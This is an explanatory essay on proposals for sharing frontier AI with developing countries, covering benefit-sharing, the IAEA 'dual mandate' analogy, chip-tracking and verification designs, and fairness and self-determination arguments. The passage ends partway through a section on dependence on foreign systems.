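# Sharing frontier AI with developing countries: access to computing power, a place at the summits, and the "dual mandate" of safety and access

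## What can be shared, and what the dual mandate means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mainly in the United States and China, and almost everyone else uses them on terms that those companies and their governments set. UN bodies, academics, governments and some of the companies themselves have proposed loosening this control by giving poorer countries more of the chips, the models or the profits. Many of these proposals would require recipients to help keep the technology safe. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose job since 1957 has been to spread nuclear technology for peaceful use and guard against its military use. Writers on the subject call this double job a "dual mandate".

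Developing countries here are the low- and middle-income countries in the World Bank's classification. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the upper limit as a national income of $14,005 per person in 2023. China fell just under that line, even though it makes frontier models and is a supplier in nearly every proposal.

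### How a frontier model is made

To make a model, developers first train it by feeding a very large body of text and other data through a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers. Training takes months on many thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model predicts the data well. The finished numbers are the model's parameters, or "weights", and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it also requires chips. The computing power used for training and inference is called "compute". More compute in training generally produces a more capable model, and more at inference can produce better answers, for example in mathematics.

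A company can share a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and offer an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. A provider can charge for an API, monitor it for misuse and cut off a customer or a whole country. Dennis and colleagues noted that in January 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in most of the world but not in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. Nobody can withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them.

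Few countries host the makers of frontier AI, mostly because each ingredient is scarce and the scarce ingredients tend to gather in the same places. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for machines that print the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia dominates the chips' design. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that if the trend held, a training run in 2030 would draw five gigawatts, the output of the largest nuclear power plants, and need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That forecast assumes that progress keeps coming mainly from more compute, and Belfield grants that better algorithms would undercut it. Skilled people are also scarce,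 and they move to where the chips and salaries are. Of the AI researchers who trained in India, reportedly only a fifth were still there in 2022.

### Resources, access and money

Dennis and colleagues use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social gains. They sort the proposals by where in the production chain the sharing happens.

The chain starts with the resources for developing AI: compute, skilled people, data, and knowledge of how to train a model. In a small example of sharing them, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced an innovation lab in Nairobi to support local organisations that build AI services, as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. A more ambitious approach would be a pool of chips that several states pay for and share, as European states do with the particle accelerators at CERN. This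 kind of sharing does the most for a country that wants to build its own systems. It also worries security officials the most, because chips that can train a model to spot crop disease can also train dangerous ones.

A company or government can also share access to finished systems through applications, APIs or open weights. In a shorter summary under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis give the example of region-based pricing, where a company charges less for the same model in lower-income countries. They think this may be easier to arrange than sharing resources, though it still requires safeguards against misuse. Recipients can use the model but have little say in how its makers build it.

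Money comes at the end of the chain. One proposal is an "AI Growth Bond", a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. Another is for companies to give away profits above some threshold. Cash is the most flexible form of sharing, since a government could spend it on clinics as easily as on computers. But it leaves the recipient as dependent on foreign technology as before, and shareholders would have to agree.

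Which of these looks best depends on the reason for sharing, and Dennis and colleagues find three reasons in the debate. The most straightforward is economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and some economists expect AI to help rich countries sooner and more, partly because it may erode poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour. The United Nations advisory body on AI warned in its final report that widening digital divides could limit the benefits to "a handful of States, companies and individuals".

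A different motive is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. The fear is dependence, because a state that runs its hospitals or tax office on a foreign model gives the model's owner leverage over it, like the leverage oil producers already have over their customers.

The remaining motive is geopolitical and applies mostly to the countries that share. They may hope to draw others into common safety standards, or to make a technology race less tempting by reducing how much the loser would lose. They may want partners to have good cyber-defences, since attacks cross borders, or they may just want allies and customers. Both leading powers have made offers of this kind. China lists "shared benefits" among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and the United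 States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI.

These motives can conflict within a single contract. Suppose an American company offers an African government cheap cloud computing on condition that it uses no other provider. Someone who cares about growth may well accept. An official in Washington may see the exclusivity as the deal's whole purpose, and an advocate of self-determination will object to the deal because of it.

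### A phrase from biodiversity law

Belfield and others use the phrase "access and benefit-sharing" for what an international AI body might do for poorer countries. They took the phrase from environmental law, where it means something rather different.

Governments opened the Convention on Biological Diversity for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. Article 15 recognises each state's authority over the genetic resources on its territory, such as a plant or microbe from which a company might develop a drug or a seed. A foreign researcher or company needs the state's prior informed consent and must agree terms with it. The state is due a fair share of the results and of any commercial benefit.

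It took a long time to turn this into working rules. Leaders at the Johannesburg summit of 2002 called for an international regime, negotiations took six years, and the parties adopted the Nagoya Protocol in Japan in October 2010. It entered into force in October 2014, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, according to the Government of Barbados' *What is the Nagoya Protocol and what is its objective?* Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, a country that requires consent must explain how to apply for it, give a clear written decision within a reasonable time and issue a permit as evidence. The company and the country also agree written terms, which may cover intellectual property, use by third parties, and what happens if a research project turns commercial. The benefits may be monetary or non-monetary.

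In biodiversity law, a developing country grants access in exchange for benefits, and it can withhold that access until it is satisfied with what it will receive. With frontier AI, the developing country is the one asking for access, which is itself the benefit. The phrase borrowed from biodiversity law doesn't explain why the owner of the chips should agree.

Developing countries have some things that AI companies and frontier states want. Dennis and colleagues point out that many of them are becoming more important markets because their populations and incomes are growing. They also have data in their own languages. Developers have tuned most leading models for English speakers, and anyone who wants a model to work well in Hausa or Quechua needs text and speech from people who use those languages. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gathered such material in dozens of underrepresented languages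 for its open Aya project. Some countries have minerals, such as Zambia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mine the copper that data centres use in large amounts. Every state also has a vote in the UN General Assembly and can stay out of agreements that others want it to join.

None of these gives a country quite the same bargaining power as a rare plant. A market gives bargaining power only to a government willing to close it, which would do some harm to its own citizens, and few poor countries have markets large enough to matter to a frontier company. Much of the world's public text is already in training sets, and no government gave prior informed consent for that. Article 10 of the Nagoya Protocol provides for the parties to consider a shared global fund for similar cases, where consent is impossible to obtain. Minerals give more bargaining power to the few countries that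 have them, though a copper mine gives no particular leverage over AI. That leaves votes and cooperation, and proposals for an "IAEA for AI" rely mostly on cooperation.

### The dual mandate

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two duties. It must try to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" worldwide, and it must ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance to further any military purpose. The term "dual mandate" is shorthand for these duties and does not appear in the Statute.

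Under Article III, the agency may supply materials, equipment, training and information, with due consideration for the "under-developed areas of the world". It applies safeguards, meaning agreed rules and checks that states follow them, to whatever it supplies. It can apply them to a state's other nuclear activities only if that state, or the parties to an arrangement, ask it to. The original design therefore ties control to assistance. The agency may not attach political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute, so a donor cannot use the agency to win a country's support in an unrelated dispute.

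Each member of the International Atomic Energy Agency has one vote in its General Conference, but a smaller Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions, and some of the Board's seats are reserved for the members most advanced in nuclear technology.

The wider bargain came later, with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. People who want an IAEA for AI often have the NPT in mind as well, because it made access conditional on inspection.

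The idea was carried over to AI in the spring and summer of 2023, at first only in its safety half. In May, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of OpenAI's leaders, argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. This body could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would concentrate on existential risk and have no part in spreading the technology. On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea of an agency like the IAEA but noted that only member states could create one, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023).

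Guterres restored the missing half, AI's benefits, five weeks later at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In his speech, published as *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body whose goal would be to help countries "maximize the benefits of AI for good" as well as to reduce risks and run agreed systems of monitoring.

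Academics then considered whether one organisation should handle both safety and access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed two separate bodies. One would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, while the other, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to underserved societies. Access to the Collaborative's technology could be a reward for joining the safety regime. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) applied the nuclear term "dual mandate" to AI. Belfield went furthest, rewriting Article II with "frontier AI models" in place of atomic energy and proposing a single International AI Agency to do both jobs.

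Critics objected to the nuclear model from the start. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the same model to work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent and collects the critics' reasons: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative.

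Belfield answers the point about detection by arguing that training is highly physical. It needs enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity, and chips from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control. This seems right about training, but the argument is much less convincing for a finished model, as Belfield partly concedes. It fails altogether for open weights, because an inspector cannot count copies of a file the way they can count fuel rods. An IAEA for AI could fairly easily apply safeguards to chips and API access, but would struggle to apply them to anything a country can download.

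Similar bargains have continued to be proposed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) returns to the NPT and adds a ladder of penalties, from compulsory repairs and closer monitoring up to export controls and the loss of shared compute. When the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) described the dialogue's central question as whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely and fairly, which restates the dual mandate.

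People who agree that the question is a good one give four different answers. Supporters of a bargain would offer chips, models or money to countries that accept safety rules and let outsiders verify compliance. Those who argue from fairness and self-determination hold that developing countries have a claim to the technology, and to a say in how others govern it, regardless of what they can offer in exchange. Advocates of controlled exports would sell the technology to chosen partners on terms that keep the chips secure and draw those partners away from rival suppliers. Those who put markets and basic infrastructure first expect companies to spread AI as they seek customers, and would spend public money on electricity, internet connections and skills before chips.

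## The case for trading access for safety commitments

A government without frontier AI wants chips and models. The countries that make them want assurance that nobody abroad will use them to build something dangerous or host developers who are escaping regulation. Supporters of a bargain think the two sides could trade. Safety rules cost money and limit what a government can do, so a country with no frontier companies has little reason to adopt them for their own sake, but it might adopt them to get the technology. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes using the benefits to compensate states for the burden of regulation, and export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the states that accept it. Ho and colleagues add that developers may refuse to export to countries whose rules they find unsuitable, so common standards could open some markets without anyone giving anything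 away.

### An agency and a chip treaty

Belfield has worked out the bargain in the most detail. It rests on regulation that each state applies at home. A company planning a training run above a set number of operations (the individual calculations that chips perform) would have to notify its government, assess the risks, protect the model against theft and share the results of safety tests. In 2024 regulators were converging on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The International AI Agency would write common standards, so that no state gains by being lax, and monitor whether companies and data centres meet them. It would also promote research, access and benefit-sharing, the half of the dual mandate that matters most to developing countries.

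A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency a means of enforcement. Article III of the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that comply with IAEA safeguards, and Belfield would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Only a few governments would have to agree, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The rule would not affect ordinary electronics, and Belfield estimates that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A state could not evade it for long by hoarding chips, since each new generation makes the last one uncompetitive within years or even months.

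Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases out of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, rather than begin with a founding conference. The institutes would begin by testing the models of 2025, then pool their methods, data and staff through an international network. Governments meeting at the AI summits would turn those methods into agreed safeguards. Monitoring would start lightly, with checks that companies had published the safety policies they promised, then move on to remote checks of how chips are being used and finally to audits of data centres. The IAEA grew at about this pace. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

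The proposal looked more feasible in 2024 than it does now. Belfield could then describe frontier regulation as government policy in the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. Two years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Congress had still not set the "basic framework" he had expected after testifying in 2023, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The United States and China have also moved further apart at the summits, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That divide is the smaller problem for the proposal, because Belfield already thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely. The gap in American law is more serious, because an agency can hardly harmonise rules that the country with the most frontier companies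 has not made.

### One country's route through it

A middle-income country might want 20,000 advanced chips for a national data centre. Hospitals, the tax office and universities would use it mostly for inference, and a few research groups would train models in local languages.

The country first has to pass laws that align its rules with the agency's safeguards, and it has to track its advanced chips. No company there is close to a frontier training run, so most of the new law would go unused, though the government would still need officials who understand it. The rules on data centres would apply from the first day.

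Once the agency finds the country compliant, the supplier states let their companies sell to it. The sellers record each chip in a registry, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip turns up somewhere it shouldn't be, the last recorded holder is responsible.

The IAEA checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the same distinction for AI. Here, inspectors would check that the 20,000 chips are in the building and being used as the government says (correctness), and that there is no second, undeclared building (completeness). The registry helps with completeness because it tracks chips from the factory and doesn't depend on the buyer's honesty.

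Much of the checking could happen remotely. The agency can confirm a chip's location by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the response, since a chip moved to another continent will respond late. Similar challenges to randomly chosen chips can show whether they are busy, without revealing what they are computing. Inspectors might also open a few racks to check for tampering. For a country that has declared its data centre to be mainly for inference, the most important check is that a known group of chips is not carrying out a large training run, which is one of three goals that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines.

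In return, the country gets permission to buy, but still pays the market price. Belfield's agency would also offer help with skills and computing infrastructure, and joint projects that use AI for public goods, but this part of the design is much less detailed than the monitoring. Belfield also proposes a frontier AI project run by the United States and its allies, and addresses what the Global South would receive in a footnote. There, Belfield sets out a moral case that everyone shares the risk and so should share the benefits, then observes that many international agreements look more like deals and leaves the Global South's bargaining power to further research.

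Permission to buy chips is also valuable only to a country that would otherwise be refused. For a country that can already order them freely, the Secure Chips Agreement would add a condition to existing trade. Belfield concedes that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent this, and that critics may see the same unfair hierarchy they see in the NPT. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market and will continue, and that under the agreement a state would at least know how to satisfy them.

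Suppose the government lets a foreign developer use the data centre for a secret training run, and the agency finds out. The supplier states stop selling the country advanced chips until it complies again. They could act quickly because they need no vote in the UN Security Council, but the effect would be gradual because the installed chips would keep working as they aged. Belfield also describes a faster penalty. Manufacturers could build in a component that slows or stops the chip unless its electronic certificate is regularly renewed. But this would also let somebody abroad switch off the computers that run the country's hospitals, which is a stronger form of dependence than the one that worries advocates of self-determination today.

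A milder restriction might suit such a country better. Manufacturers can limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer can run models on them but cannot join them into a large training cluster. Belfield suggests that supplier states might export these chips to countries they would not trust with the normal kind. The limit would have little effect on hospitals but might greatly hinder the research groups training language models.

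### What other designs offer and require

Three other designs tie access to safety in different ways. Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, and O'Keefe proposes a club of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. The most recent design is in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, a group convened at Oxford.

| Design | Offer to the recipient | Condition |
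|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to buy advanced chips; some help with skills and infrastructure | Frontier AI rules at home, chip tracking, monitoring and eventually inspection |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Suitable models at fair prices, with education and infrastructure | Peaceful use, and possibly membership of a safety regime |
| Chips for Peace | A choice among subsidised models, help adapting them, inference capacity, training and cash | Safety regulation at home and joint controls against non-members |
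| Oxford framework | A share of economic gains, technology transfer and training | Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities |

The Collaborative would buy on behalf of countries with little purchasing power. It would follow the example of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies and promises to buy vaccines before anyone has made them. The Collaborative could similarly pay frontier companies for models that work in neglected languages, or set prices that poorer users can afford. It could also use its own systems defensively, for example to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. Ho and colleagues write that the obstacles to benefiting from AI go far beyond access, and that it is unclear whether the Collaborative would do more for poor countries than other development programmes. They also worry that it could not share powerful general-purpose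 systems without spreading dangerous ones, and they would consider excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends.

O'Keefe's plan is more generous than Belfield's and puts more of the burden on rich states. States that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, and the recipients would be "in the driver's seat" in working out which benefits they wanted. One practical reason O'Keefe gives for this generosity is that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. But a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had already received. The benefits therefore have to be ones that a state can use only while it honours the agreement.

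Access that the supplier can withdraw meets this test best. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other governments, lists several ways to adjust such access. The supplier could share a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a general model one to three generations behind the best. It could also monitor use, limit speed and offer access only through an API. The essay calls this benefit-sharing, and reserves "power-sharing" for concessions that change the balance of power between giver and receiver, such as a real say in how the most advanced models are developed. Benefits might be enough to win a safety law from a small state, but according to the essay, they would probably not persuade China to stop its own frontier AI development.

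But the ability to withdraw access, which reassures the supplier, worries the customer. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A government that had passed a frontier AI law in exchange for its health ministry's access to such a model would have lost the service despite keeping its side of the bargain. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats credibility as a central problem and suggests treaties, outside verification, and valuable assets that a party would forfeit if it broke its word. It also doubts that these would hold if one country got so far ahead that it could break its promises with little consequence.

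Adan and colleagues begin from the recipients' needs. Their framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Safety is a condition of the sharing, but the main aim is to distribute fairly rather than to secure compliance. Some of the detail came from a workshop in September 2025. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), participants suggested a shared public infrastructure of models, datasets and computing credits, with a first hub on India's national supercomputers. They also suggested pooling patents on important AI techniques, as health agencies have done for life-saving medicines.

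The workshop also wanted governments at the New Delhi summit to commit to open-weight models. This fits poorly with trading access for safety commitments, because a supplier cannot take open weights back from a country that breaks the terms. The workshop proposed to address this by putting safety standards and responsible licences in place from the start, but these would do little to stop users who chose to ignore them.

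### Support in 2026

OpenAI was the most persistent advocate among the companies. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Altman said at the New Delhi summit in February that the world may need something like the IAEA, especially one that could respond rapidly to change. In May, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said OpenAI would support a US-led global body that included China, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Altman came closest to proposing the full bargain in the *Financial Times* in July, when he called for a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

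OpenAI has a commercial interest in Altman's forum, which would bring it new customers along with new rules. Axios noted that some kinds of regulation could favour the leading laboratories over smaller competitors. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it makes it more important to ask who decides which safety commitments are required in exchange for access. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had also backed the idea of an international watchdog, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred stricter rules like those of the American aviation regulator.

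Policy researchers have put more emphasis on access. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the UN's new forum adopt a framework for access to AI infrastructure, with regional hubs, shared compute and a voluntary trust fund, alongside safeguards for elections and public information. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, want the G7 to establish enforceable guarantees of "safe and durable access" to compute, data, models and platforms. Their proposal would address the health ministry's problem directly, since it would bind suppliers as well as customers. In November *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) called for "controlled" flows of compute and algorithms to developing countries, and cited the technology-transfer provisions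 in the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement as a precedent.

The timetables are ambitious. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a "Grand Bargain", in which the United States and China would begin negotiating at once and set up a first version of a UN-convened international agency by 2028.

### Can inspectors safeguard software?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that an "IAEA for AI" might copy the nuclear agency's form without the knowledge on which its authority rests, because inspectors can weigh uranium but have no equivalent way to measure AI capabilities. Belfield replies that a big training run is as physical as a uranium plant, but that reply works only if dangerous models continue to need very big runs.

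That dependence is a weakness. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching GPT-4 four years later would cost about a hundredth as much. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. If these algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model below the 2024 threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a regulator using that threshold would miss it. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time so that it always caught only the few largest systems, but it may have to fall if the aim is to catch dangerous models.

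Belfield notes that Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model released in 2024, with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 chips in a data centre drawing 27 megawatts. Such a building is still easy to find, but it looks like many other data centres. The five-gigawatt site that Belfield forecasts for 2030 would draw nearly 200 times as much power and would be hard to mistake for anything else. If an agency lowered its threshold to cover training on Llama 3's scale, it would have to watch many more sites and clear many more harmless projects.

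The imagined country's data centre, with its 20,000 chips, would be larger than the one Meta used. The country might lack the staff or methods to train a frontier model there, but a foreign developer could bring both, and a training run below 10²⁶ operations would not require notification. If training keeps getting cheaper, inspecting a modest national data centre will matter more than Belfield assumed, and the penalty for cheating will get weaker, because a country that can do more with old chips would lose less if its supply of new ones were cut off.

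Regulators could test what a model can do and focus less on how much compute it used. Belfield accepts that this would be more direct, but the tests come too late to stop a model from being made or stolen. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The reply to the software objection holds for finding chips and checking how people use them, but it cannot justify a fixed compute threshold between ordinary and dangerous training if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

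Even good inspections would not guarantee a prompt response to violations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites Iran, where inspectors could identify violations but the consequences took decades to arrive. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Consequences are easier to impose with chips than with uranium, because the few suppliers can stop the next shipment themselves, though they would have to be willing to do so.

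### Promoting and policing in one body

From 1954, American law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics accused it of being lax about reactor safety and radiation limits to keep the industry growing. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, transferring regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

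An international AI agency could face the same conflict. If its staff took pride in the number of countries they had brought into the scheme, they would find it awkward to report one for cheating. Chip companies would also be unhappy with such reports, since each finding of non-compliance would lose them a sale.

Belfield's best evidence that one agency can promote a technology and guard against its misuse is the IAEA, which has done both since 1957 and which, according to Belfield, most assessments rate as remarkably successful. The comparison is a little too favorable to Belfield's proposed agency. National regulators license nuclear plants, while the IAEA's safeguards are meant to detect whether a state has diverted material to weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, approved the same plants it was promoting. Belfield's agency would fall between the two, because it would encourage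 countries to use the chips and also judge the national rules on which chip sales depended.

Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the standards body from the Collaborative. This keeps nearly all of the bargain, since the Collaborative could still require a clean report from the standards body before supplying anything. O'Keefe divides enforcement more widely among the central organisation's inspectors, reviews by other member states, and the intelligence and law enforcement agencies of powerful members. One lenient office would then matter less, although a poor country might reasonably ask which countries' intelligence agencies would do the checking.

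For developing countries, the more likely danger may be that the agency neglects its mandate to promote access. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South feel the benefit-sharing programmes of bodies like the IAEA have fallen short of their aspirations. The frontier states would pay most of a new agency's budget, and they care most about inspection. A separate Collaborative with its own money would at least make it harder for those states to spend the access budget on inspectors.

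## The case for access as a matter of fairness and self-determination

In all of these designs, a country earns access by accepting rules and can lose it by breaking them. Many governments and campaigners in developing countries think their countries shouldn't have to earn access. Some argue that richer countries owe them a share of the technology. Others argue that they need their own AI so that they don't depend on suppliers who set conditions.

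The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries at the United Nations, presented the governments' case for access at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. Uruguay spoke for the Group and for China, which joins its statements but does not consider itself a member. The Group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the next divide will be over "the capacity to shape technology". It wants its members to be able to develop, adapt and govern AI, and to keep their "policy space", meaning their freedom to choose their own policies. It asked for permanent, funded programmes to strengthen universities, regulators and public administrations.

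These requests build on the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. The Compact set up the Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build up countries' AI capacity. The Group repeated the word "voluntary" in Geneva. If rich countries owe this money, it is odd to make payment voluntary. But governments that negotiate by consensus tend to ask for what they might get, and they have left campaigners and philosophers to argue that the money is owed.

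### What richer countries might owe

Campaigners usually base their case on what developing countries contribute to AI. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports a joint statement by two networks of such groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The networks say the AI industry depends on the "devalued, dehumanizing labor" of people who help train models, and on the South's minerals, land, energy and water. They say communities there supply the "scaffolding" but have no say in how AI is built. They want AI cooperation to follow "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy. Under it, every state has duties, but richer states have larger ones because they did more to cause the problem.

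The South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries' governments, makes a similar point about data in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warns that these countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. It wants governments to treat such data as a sovereign resource, control how others mine it and share in the proceeds.

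Contributing to AI supports a narrower claim than campaigners make. Someone in Nairobi who labels violent images for low pay has a strong claim to better pay, and to treatment if the work has harmed them. It is less clear whether this gives Kenya's government a claim to chips, or what a country with no data workers and no copper should get. People in rich countries also wrote much of the text in the training sets, mostly without payment.

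Exposure to risk is a broader basis for a fairness claim, because a catastrophe caused by frontier AI could affect countries that had no part in building it. The South Centre points to more immediate harms, such as AI's unequal effects on workers in developing countries. But people exposed to a danger might more naturally ask for it to be reduced than ask for a share of the profits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, avoid these difficulties by not relying on contribution. Their "Central Claim" is that everyone, including people who did nothing to create advanced technologies, has a moral claim to benefit materially from them. By "advanced" they mean technologies that could transform many parts of life and do enormous good. They argue that an opportunity to benefit isn't enough, since many people could never take it up. They give five grounds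 for the claim: human rights, the good that sharing would do, the luck of where people are born, the worldwide practice of building knowledge that every invention depends on, and injustice in the global economy. They think no single ground settles the matter, but that together the five cover most cases.

The argument from human rights starts from people's basic rights to adequate food, health care, shelter and education. When a technology is the only way to secure such a right, as a drug can be in an epidemic, the urgency of the need can override the owner's right to control it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would extend this to cases where technology is merely the best feasible way. They also point to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision in 1948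 because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this argument has limits. It may apply to some technologies and not others, it does not settle whether companies must act as well as states, and it weakens once people's basic needs are met. They also accept that many standard uses of AI may not yet be necessary for securing human rights. For now, then, the case for access depends heavily on the other four grounds.

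The Central Claim also differs from what the Group of 77 wants. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh keep the claim to benefit separate from any right to say how a technology is governed, though they think such a right probably exists too. A company that gave everyone on earth a free and reliable medical assistant would go a long way towards satisfying the Central Claim, but the Group of 77's members would still have no capacity to shape the technology.

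### The cost of arriving late

The developmental argument is that a late start does lasting damage. In Geneva the Group of 77 cited the scientific panel's preliminary report, which found that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated. According to the Group, the report also warns that without sustained investment in skills and institutions, AI may reinforce existing inequalities.

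A late start matters, even though a latecomer can buy a better product for less, because the country also lacks the software and skills that develop around the product. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw on work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg on "general purpose technologies" such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. These spread into many uses, keep improving, and lead people to invent other things that make them more valuable. Suppose a country's hospitals start using AI and reorganise their records around it. Local firms then write software for the hospitals, and universities train people to work at the firms. A better model is then worth more to this country than to one that has only the model. A country that starts ten years later must build all of this while its firms compete with others that have had ten years of practice.

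Telephones are a partial counterexample. Most low-income countries got them late and skipped much of the landline network by going straight to mobile phones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves cite evidence that phones there helped people earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also been falling quickly, which favours those who wait. The developmental argument is therefore more convincing for building and adapting AI, which people learn by doing, than for using it. The South Centre makes the related point that access without "the capability to use it does not amount to inclusion".

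A delay in access does harm even if a country later catches up. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. A Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, demonstrated a similar device in 1723, and within a decade forceps were becoming standard practice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that by then many women and children had died who might have lived.

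### Dependence on foreign systems

The political argument concerns who controls the systems a country relies on. Lean cites an analysis by RAND, an American think tank, of visits to the websites of the main large language models. In August 2025, American models received about 93% of visits worldwide and Chinese models about 6%. These figures exclude open-weight models that people run on their own computers, so they probably understate the Chinese share. They still show how few suppliers most users have.

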